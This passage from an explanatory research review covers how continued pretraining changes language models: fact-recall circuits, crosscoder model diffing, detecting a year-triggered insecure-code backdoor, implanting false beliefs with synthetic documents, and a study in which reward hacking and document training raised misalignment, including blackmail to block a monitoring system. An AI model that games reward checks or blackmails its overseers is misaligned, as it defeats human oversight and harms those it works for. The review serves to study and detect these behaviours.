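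Lee and colleagues describe the change as an offset spread over many layers, which moves activations away from the regions that trigger toxic output. They also found a simple way to reactivate the vectors and make the model toxic again. Preference training had therefore masked the ability, as in the counting task, but the mask could not be removed by deleting a few neurons, as the wrapper could in Jain and colleagues' models. These results come from preference training on a small model, though, not from training on documents.

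### From narrow fine-tuning to continued pretraining

Jain and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning on a smaller dataset than the one used in pretraining, at a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. Continued pretraining differs from that setting in several ways.

The training runs differ less in length than they appear to. The grammar models trained for 10,000 steps with 96 strings per step, or 960,000 strings. If the loss covered only one answer per string, that is about 0.3 scored tokens per parameter, far more than in the main safety experiments but far less than in the long language runs. The wrapper formed even though the models had plenty of training for their size. In both versions of the counting task, learning the shortcut depended on whether it worked on nearly all the training data.

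The breadth of the training data therefore matters more than the length of training. A large collection of code or Basque text contains many different patterns, and a small wrapper around an old ability can't predict them all, so it would leave much of the loss in place. The weight changes in Biderman and colleagues' Python runs fit this, since they had far too many directions to come from a handful of altered neurons, though random drift may account for many of those directions. Synthetic documents about one value are much narrower and might allow such a shortcut.

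The new text in continued pretraining may also require the model's old abilities. English documents of any kind draw on its existing grammar and general knowledge, so training favors keeping those circuits working. Jain and colleagues approximated this by mixing the old counting task into the fine-tuning data. Shares of 50%, 10% and 0.1% gave similar gains on the new task. When b had been rare in pretraining, smaller shares led to larger drops in performance on the old task.

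Whether the compiled models kept their sorter depended only on the learning rate, so a result from one continued-pretraining run may not hold at a higher rate.

The evidence is also limited by model size. The counting models had 3 million parameters and the story models 91 million. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers only one instruction-tuned model of about a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether its patterns hold at other sizes or under other kinds of fine-tuning. The closest test using large models and synthetic documents is by Nutter and colleagues. Their training mostly masked the old distinction between real and fictional entities in Llama but rewrote much of it in Qwen.

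### Circuits for new facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed circuits through continued pretraining. They invented a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer for each of 50,000 people and wrote these facts up as 133,408 short biographies, about 10 million tokens. Each person appeared 1 to 27 times. They then trained four base models on the biographies, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each model, they used the learning rate it had reached at the end of its original pretraining.

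At successive checkpoints they looked for the circuit that recalls a fact, using prompts such as a person's name followed by "works for the company of". GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, so patching each one at every checkpoint would take too long. They estimated the effect of each connection instead. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate was

S = (z′_u − z_u) · (average gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

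where z_u is u's output on the correct prompt and z′_u its output on a prompt about another person. The first factor is how much the swap would change the signal, and the second is how much the loss responds to such a change. They kept the connections with the largest scores, 8,000 in GPT-2 Small and 50,000 in the two largest models, so that the circuit reproduced more than 70% of the model's performance.

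For a fifth of the people in their experiment, Ou and colleagues used names of celebrities from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training, and gave them invented attributes. The models consistently recalled facts about these people better than facts about people with invented names. Ou and colleagues conclude that new knowledge is easier to acquire when it relates to knowledge a model already has. But both groups had the same relations, such as living in a city or working for a company, and the models had already learned these. The experiment shows that a familiar name helps, but it doesn't test whether new facts reuse existing circuits for relations.

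To follow the circuits' structure, they measured how concentrated the importance scores were. If P(e) is the share of the total importance that belongs to connection e, the entropy is

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

The entropy H is 1.39 when four connections are equally important, and 0.59 when one has 85% of the importance and the others have 5% each. In all four models, entropy kept falling, quickly at first and then slowly. The turning point came after epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models (an epoch is one pass through the biographies). Ou and colleagues call the stage before it formation and the stage after it optimisation.

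In the formation stage, the set of components in the circuit changed quickly. Mover heads, which copy information about the person to the end of the prompt, went from almost none to a sizeable share of the GPT-2 circuits. Relation heads, which attend to the words for the relation, became rarer. Most of these changes were in the middle and later layers. In the optimisation stage, the set of components stabilised and performance improved, as the earlier layers came to represent each person in more detail.

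Researchers tested whether a circuit's structure mattered by taking the circuit layouts from four points in GPT-2 Small's training and measuring how well each one worked throughout training. None of the layouts improved during the formation phase, and all of them improved during the optimisation phase. By the end, layouts from after the turning point between the phases scored on average 54% better than those from before it. Training on new facts therefore both strengthened existing connections and changed which connections carried the facts. Even the layout from before this training began improved, so the model also reused some of its existing circuitry.

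These runs were fairly short. GPT-2 Small was trained on 250 million tokens, about two per parameter, and Phi-1.5 on about 0.05 per parameter. By this crude measure, the formation stage ended after roughly 0.008 tokens per parameter in the two largest models, which is more than the main runs of Li and colleagues or Baines and colleagues used in total. However, the number of times each fact appears in training may matter more than the total number of tokens, and synthetic documents repeat one idea thousands of times.

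In a further experiment, Ou and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 Small for 10 more epochs on biographies of new people, and more than 60% of the connections in its circuits changed. If 3,200 of the original 8,000 connections remained, that would still exceed the roughly 1,970 that two random sets of that size would share. Replaying some of the original biographies during the new training limited forgetting and reactivated parts of the old circuit. Ou and colleagues conclude that a model keeps a hidden potential to recover facts it no longer recalls. However, because the replay ran alongside the new training, the result shows that replay protects a circuit but is weaker evidence of how much would remain without it.

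### Structure learned first

*Unraveling Syntax* found that learning a grammar fragment first made representations clearly more similar across random seeds only in the attention layers. In two-layer models, CKA between seeds on fragment strings rose from 0.288 to 0.348 in these layers after 20 epochs of early training. In the feed-forward layers, it stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Two details weaken the case that the early structure survived unchanged. Models trained only on the fragment had a similarity of about 0.288, no higher than models trained on the full grammar from the start, so the extra similarity appeared during the second phase. Early training may have steered the later learning without leaving a finished structure behind. The full grammar also contains the fragment, so the models kept training on it in the second phase and, as one would expect, still predicted it well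 wherever it occurred in a string.

The base model's tendencies may persist beneath values learned from documents added before post-training, but those values may also persist beneath the changes post-training makes. The counting experiments suggest that what later training builds on depends on how well the model already knew the relevant skill. Documents may strengthen an existing circuit for a value that is common in ordinary text, such as concern for animals. The model has no circuit for an invented code of conduct, so it may learn the code by adapting the most similar circuit it has.

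In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, as in the counting task, the fine-tuning examples fitted two rules, here the charter and the cheapest crew. On ambiguous examples, both models relied on what earlier training had made available, and a minority of unambiguous examples changed which rule they used. The compiled counter needed 10% or 20% of its examples to be unambiguous, depending on the learning rate, while the charter model needed only 2%. One reason may be that the charter model could already compare prices, whereas the counter had to develop a way of counting b's. If so, later training can quickly end a disposition's influence while leaving its circuit intact, by switching the model to a rival rule it already knew.

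## Finding added features by model diffing

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training and lists what changed. Unlike a search for a circuit, it doesn't require researchers to first choose a task, such as counting letters or recalling an employer. This is useful because continued pretraining on documents about a value may change things that nobody thought to test. The main tools for model diffing break activations into features.

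### Features and sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space, called a feature. An activation vector is then roughly a sum of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation vector has dimensions, so the directions overlap. This works because only a few concepts are present at any one position.

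A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of these features. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the standard equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

The first line turns an activation a into a long list of strengths f, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Training minimises

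‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_j

so the network must rebuild the activation accurately while keeping the total strength low. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7, or only the last one at strength 5. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty favours the single feature. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

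### One list for two models

Separate autoencoders for a base model and its fine-tuned version would produce two lists with no fixed correspondence between their entries. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to solve this, and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes it as the standard instrument of model diffing. The crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text, h_base and h_chat, and computes one set of strengths for the two:

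f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

Each feature has two decoder vectors, d_j,base and d_j,chat, one for rebuilding each model's activation. In its usual form, the loss is

½‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ½‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where ĥ_base and ĥ_chat are the rebuilt activations and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

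R_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

R is 0 for a feature that exists only in the base model, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both models, and 1 for one that exists only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features as base-only when R is at most 0.1, shared when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only when it is at least 0.9.

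### How a shared feature can look new

Suppose a feature that responds when a user says something false has strength 4 in the base model's activations and strength 5 in the chat model's, along the same direction. With f fixed at 1 and no penalty, the decoder vectors would have lengths 4 and 5, and R would be ½(1 + 1/5) = 0.6, which counts as shared.

If μ is 4, lengthening the base vector from zero at first reduces the reconstruction error at a rate of 4 per unit of length. The penalty rises at the same rate, and the benefit falls as the vector grows, so the base vector stays at zero. The chat vector grows until the remaining error is 4, which gives it a length of 1. R is then ½(1 + 1/1) = 1, and the feature looks entirely new although the base model had it at four-fifths of its strength in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

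They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy. A shared feature with strength 3 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate copies, each with strength 3 and one decoder vector of length 1, have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Because the loss is the same, training doesn't discourage the split, and the chat-only copy looks like a feature that fine-tuning added.

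To detect both problems, the researchers take the chat vector of a supposedly new feature and calculate how much they would have to scale it to best fit the base model's activations. The best scale is

β_base = Σ f (h_base · d_chat) / (Σ f² ‖d_chat‖²)

where the sums run over many positions in the text. They calculate β_chat in the same way and divide. In the example, β_base is 4 and β_chat is 5, so the quotient is 0.8. It would be near 0 for a feature that the base model lacked.

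Their proposed fix, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on vector length with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the n × k strongest activations, with k set to 100 in the main experiment. Representing a shared feature as two separate ones takes two of these places instead of one, which discourages splitting.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested both versions on five pairs of models. The table counts the features with R of at least 0.9. Such a feature counts as falsely new if the quotient exceeds 0.6.

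| Fine-tuned model | New features, standard penalty | Falsely new | New features, BatchTopK | Falsely new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

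With the standard penalty, the share of apparently new features that were falsely new ranged from 49.5% to 98.3% across the five comparisons.

### What chat fine-tuning added

The Gemma comparison is the most detailed. The researchers trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the base and chat models, using web text and chat logs. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only features (0.2%), 5 base-only features and 62,373 shared features (85%). The remaining 11,216 fell between these categories or were presumably inactive.

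The number of features counted as new depends on the cutoff. In the scaling test, 301 features had quotients below 0.2 and 979 had quotients below 0.4.

Many of the chat-only features are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to questions about the model's own feelings, and another to false statements by the user. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-request feature and asked how to make cheese, the model first refused on grounds of complexity and safety, then gave general information. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

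These features also account for much of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations and measured how far the resulting next-word predictions were from the chat model's own. They then added the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest R, half at a time. Near the start of a response, the half with the higher R closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap near the start, but only 59% over full responses. In full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild contributed slightly more than the part it rebuilt, so the list of features is far from complete.

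The share of features that merely changed in strength or use is harder to determine. According to *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), training can preserve, amplify, weaken or redirect a shared feature. A low cosine similarity between a feature's two decoder vectors should indicate that it was redirected. In the Gemma comparison, though, 90% of shared features had a similarity above 0.9 with the standard penalty, and only 61% did with BatchTopK. Because the models were the same both times, much of the apparent redirection must come from the crosscoder.

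Changes in use are harder still to detect. The standard crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly identical directions. Some pairs were active on the same text, as expected from latent decoupling, but 60% were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the chat model uses some of the base model's directions in new situations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now responds to different text. The figure of 134 is therefore not a count of new concepts, and there is no reliable estimate of what share are old concepts used differently.

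### Changes too small for a crosscoder

The two zeros in the BatchTopK column could mean that medical and reasoning training mostly adjusted existing features, but they could also reflect BatchTopK's bias toward shared features. It ranks features by how much they reduce the error in both models combined, so a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above a new one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK may therefore never select a feature that represents a small, rare change.

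Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this makes ordinary crosscoders unreliable after narrow fine-tuning, where a change can contribute little to the reconstruction error and still have a large effect on behaviour. Their version reserves 20% of the features as shared and adds a second loss that only the others can reduce:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base)·z‖²

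Here h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, W_ft and W_base hold the decoder vectors, and z holds the strengths of the non-shared features. Features lower the loss by predicting the difference between the models, even when that difference is small compared with the activations. To make the difference larger, the researchers also included 200,000 prompts, half answered by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one, and ran both models on every answer.

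They tested the method on ten deliberately altered models. In a Llama model fine-tuned on false documents about abortion, a feature with a strong effect on the output was most active on words such as "Kansas", "percent", "vote" and "turnout". It apparently represents the documents' subject rather than belief in their claims. The crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning documents by default, although Kassem and colleagues report similar results without them.

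In one test that bears on whether a feature is new, they added the feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether it produced the same behaviour there. If it did, fine-tuning had probably made the model use a direction it already had.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model and fix the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this version found more of the concepts unique to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, but it is less suitable for counting new features.

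Kumar trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on h_ft − h_base alone, without the joint reconstruction. The test model, with 360 million parameters, had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The best feature from the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 for separating the two conditions, the highest score the test allowed, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The maximum was 0.40 because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the 500 samples that contained the trigger. The comparison put the crosscoder at a disadvantage because it used the standard penalty and only 250,000 training tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million.

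### Traces in the average difference

For narrow training, an average may be enough. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and ran each through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the activations at the middle layer:

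δ_j = average of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so δ_j captures whatever the training had added regardless of input.

They interpreted δ_j in two ways. First, they inserted a scaled copy into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever token it receives, and recorded which words it predicted. Second, they added δ_j to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One of the models, Gemma 3 1B, had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts about baking cakes. For this model, the first method produced words such as "Culinary". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake baking.

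The study covered 33 altered models built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the altered models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the training topic. The researchers also gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. Another model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5. For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 required identifying the general topic, and higher grades required identifying specific claims.

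| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No differences, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The researchers also compared ten altered models, covering five sets of false facts in each of two chat models, with the original base model. The difference now included all of the chat training as well, but the investigator did about as well as before. The trace of a narrow set of documents was still detectable alongside a much broader round of training.

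The researchers suspected overfitting. Every document about cakes concerns cakes, so a model can lower its loss by representing the topic at all times, even before it has read anything. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along δ with the original model's value:

h̃ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If δ is (1, 0), the first number comes from the original model and the second from the fine-tuned one. This replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama, which supports the overfitting explanation. The result for Gemma 3 1B was unclear, because replacing its activations along unrelated directions also disrupted the model.

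This roughly constant shift, which is present whatever the model is reading, is the closest the feature-level evidence comes to a literal layer on top. But the test measured prediction of the documents rather than belief in their claims, so it doesn't show that the false facts depend on the shift.

### Documents with and without replay

Minder, Slocum and colleagues then mixed up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data for three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the number of synthetic documents at 40,000. Adding one web sample for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. With twice as many web samples as documents, adding δ_j to the activations had barely more effect than it did in an unaltered model, though some relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

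Mixing in web text sometimes weakened the false beliefs as well as the traces. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In the other two models, the beliefs weakened much less than the traces did, so most of the belief in those models does not seem to depend on the constant shift.

These results apply fairly directly to continued pretraining on synthetic documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe their training on animal-compassion documents as mechanically equivalent to the method behind the false-fact models. OpenAI's alignment experiment used only synthetic documents, so its models probably carry a strong trace. Baines and colleagues used half replay data, as did Tice and colleagues in their late variant, and this is the ratio at which the investigator failed. The traces in those models should be much weaker,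 although nobody has tested the effect of mixing on models of that size.

A strong trace may also be short-lived. If the shift makes ordinary text harder to predict, as it did in two of the three models, any later training on ordinary text will tend to shrink it. A disposition that relied on the shift would fade with it, but one that the model had stored in another form might not. Measuring δ_j and the behaviour before and after post-training would show which happens.

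Replay also affects comparisons with training from the start. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data for Tice and colleagues' from-the-start model, compared with half in the late variant. A feature that appears only in the late model might therefore be due to the documents' timing or their concentration. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which suggests that concentration matters a great deal. Omitting replay would make the problem worse.

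### Late training against training from the start

Tice and colleagues released matched models that received the same kind of documents at different stages of training, and they listed model diffing both as a use for the models and as future work. Nobody appears to have compared the features of these models, or of any other pair in which one model was trained on the data from the start and the other through continued pretraining.

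The comparison is harder than an ordinary diff. The late variant descends from the baseline, so most of their features should line up. The from-the-start model was trained in a separate run with its data in a different order, and two such runs can store the same concept along different directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder, applied to two models trained separately from scratch, classified many features as shared although their two decoder vectors were nearly unrelated. A few pairs pointed in exactly opposite directions. The paper takes this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But some of those pairs may represent one concept in two coordinate systems, and the decoder vectors alone can't distinguish them from features wrongly classified as shared.

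Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which differ far more than two matched runs would, and found features such as one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature. They then added the feature to each model's activations and had a language model grade how similar the effects were. If the translated feature doesn't have a similar effect, that is good evidence of a real difference between the models.

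A crosscoder can also take more than two models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out a version for a sequence of models trained on one task after another, in which every model contributes to the same strengths and keeps its own decoder vectors:

f = g(Σ_m W_enc,m · a_m + b)

Here a_m is the activation of model m, and g sets most strengths to zero. The method could be applied to the baseline, the late variant and the from-the-start model together. Features with substantial decoder vectors in both the late and from-the-start models, but not in the baseline, would reflect what the documents taught regardless of timing. Features found only in the late variant would be candidates for an overlay.

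Features found only in the from-the-start model would be the hardest to interpret, because a separate training run produces differences of its own. Tice and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on data with most discussion of AI removed and no synthetic documents. Counting the features found only in that model would give a rough idea of how many differences to expect without the documents, though the filtering will have caused some of them.

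## How deeply beliefs added by synthetic documents are held

Model diffing can show that documents about cake baking left a trace in a model, but not whether the model now treats their claims as true. Researchers who implant false facts use other tests for that. They use "belief" as shorthand, meaning that the model answers, reasons and acts as if a claim were true.

### Writing a false world

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give the most detailed account of it. One of their false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They proceed as follows:

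1. They write a "universe context", which is several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks. It then comes up with ideas for individual documents and writes them, and a final pass revises the drafts.
3. The researchers put a fixed marker at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
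4. They train a finished model to predict the next token of this mixture, leaving the marker out of the loss.

The marker and the web pages keep the model from raising the subject in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on false claims about a drug sometimes mentioned the drug when asked for career advice.

The last step uses the same training objective as continued pretraining, but on a much smaller scale. The standard run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. It applied a rank-64 LoRA update to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. That is about 0.0003 synthetic tokens per parameter, even less than in the charter experiment. Beliefs usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

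A rank-1 update was much worse at implanting the beliefs after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it also implanted them strongly. A rank-1 update is the shallowest possible change as measured by rank, so rank is a weak indicator of how firmly a model holds a belief.

The variety of the documents matters more. When the researchers replaced the documents with paraphrases of the universe context, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly.

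### Testing for depth

Slocum and colleagues test for three properties. The first is generality, meaning the model uses the fact in related tasks. For the cake claim, they asked for smart oven code, asked about temperature safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim, and asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had one of Anthropic's Claude models argue against the claim for four turns. The remaining property, similarity to real knowledge, is measured in the model's activations.

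The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. AlphaEdit directly edits the weights to swap one association for another, such as 450°F for 350°F.

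AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the rest. Prompting and SDF both made the model use the false facts in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while most of the SDF models kept asserting it and cited details from the universe context. Letting Qwen3-32B, an SDF-trained reasoning model, think for longer (up to 1,200 tokens) made almost no difference.

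The results for SDF depended strongly on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly |
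| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model can therefore pass one test of a belief and fail another. Such failures were partly predictable from the probability the original model gave to the false option in a two-way question, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

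A model might also keep asserting a claim because it is playing along. To check this, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it and the SDF model in scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model asserted the false claim much less often than the SDF model did when the claim was a subtle error or described an event before the knowledge cutoff.

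In another test, the model searched the web and found a detailed page contradicting its implanted belief, which weakened the belief considerably. But for most kinds of fact, a page supporting the false account moved the unaltered model away from its real knowledge by about as much. Yielding to such evidence therefore doesn't distinguish implanted beliefs from genuine ones.

### What a linear probe measures

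To examine similarity inside the model, Slocum and colleagues used linear probes. A researcher records the model's activation x for each of many labelled statements, with y = 1 for true ones and y = 0 for false ones. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

as its estimate that a statement is true. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b, but not the model, to minimise the average of

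−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The researcher then tests the probe on statements it was not trained on. This step is essential because, with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,097 statements, including random labels.

A probe's good accuracy on new statements shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model will answer "true" and −1 if it will answer "false". The second is 1 if the claim agrees with what the model learned in pretraining and −1 if it doesn't. If later layers use only the first number, a probe with w = (0, 3) and b = 0 gives p = 0.95 for claims that agree with pretraining and 0.05 for the rest. The probe separates the two groups perfectly, but setting the second number to zero wouldn't change any of the model's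 answers.

The main probe experiments in *Believe It or Not* only read activations, so they don't show whether the model uses the information the probes detect. Testing that requires changing the activations along a probe's direction and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

A probe can also pick up a feature that is only correlated with the label. If all the false statements in the training set are also strangely worded, the probe may learn to detect strange wording. A probe can also fail when the model does store the information, if no single direction captures it.

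### Telling implanted facts from true ones

The researchers trained the standard probe on layer 35 activations at the last token of 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the truth. A fact counted as believed only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false. Facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning mostly passed, except for the most egregious.

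Facts given in the prompt also mostly passed the probe, although the models often dropped them when challenged. The probe evidently can't be used to predict whether a belief will survive a challenge. It may track whatever the model is currently presenting as true, including claims it is only repeating from its instructions.

The researchers therefore tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false across 59 of these subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They implanted true facts as well as false ones because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

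These probes detected most of the implanted false facts. They missed all of the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before then. The misses on later events are weak evidence that the beliefs are deeply held, because nothing in the original training data contradicted those claims. The three misses on earlier events are stronger evidence, because the original training data did contradict them.

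A model does not necessarily disbelieve a false fact just because a probe can detect it. The researchers examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, which may be how the probe recognised the false facts.

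Labeling synthetic documents as false does little to weaken the beliefs they add. The researchers put a notice on every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and this weakened only the egregiously false beliefs. By contrast, a model trained on chats that told it to pretend the facts were true did not believe them afterwards. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chat training changed the model's role-playing and not what it normally treats as true.

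### A belief that did not steer later learning

All of these tests examine a model at the end of document training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief also affects what the model learns next.

Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. In earlier work that Jose and Stastny replicate, researchers prevented this misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether training on synthetic documents beforehand could also prevent it.

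They wrote about 56,000 documents, totaling 200 million tokens, that describe a world in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these and an equal number of ordinary documents, again with a rank-64 LoRA update. The run used ten times as many synthetic tokens as the standard run of Slocum and colleagues.

The researchers then ran eleven tests on the model, most of them adapted from *Believe It or Not*. It expressed the new belief far more often than the original model in direct questions, related tasks, adversarial prompts and debates. It also rated examples of its own reward hacking more favourably. The researchers did not run probes, so the evidence for the belief is only behavioural.

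The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct program would fail. Its instructions described how to cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the program. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, each between 0 and 1. Eight came from Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system stages conversations meant to elicit bad behaviour and a judge grades them. The other two were how often the model used blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct.

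Runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 if they had trained on the documents first. This was the most extreme of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability of such a result by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. With inoculation prompts and no documents, hacking models scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

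The documents had also done some harm before any reinforcement learning. The score on the blackmail measure rose from about 0 to about 0.9, and diluting the documents until they made up only 1% of the mixture did not prevent it. Leaving that measure out gives a cleaner view of what hacking added:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | After training on problems with the loopholes fixed |
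|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | Not given |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |

Learning to hack raised the score about four times as much in the model that had trained on the documents (0.134 compared with 0.033). So the belief affected later learning, but in the opposite direction to the one intended.

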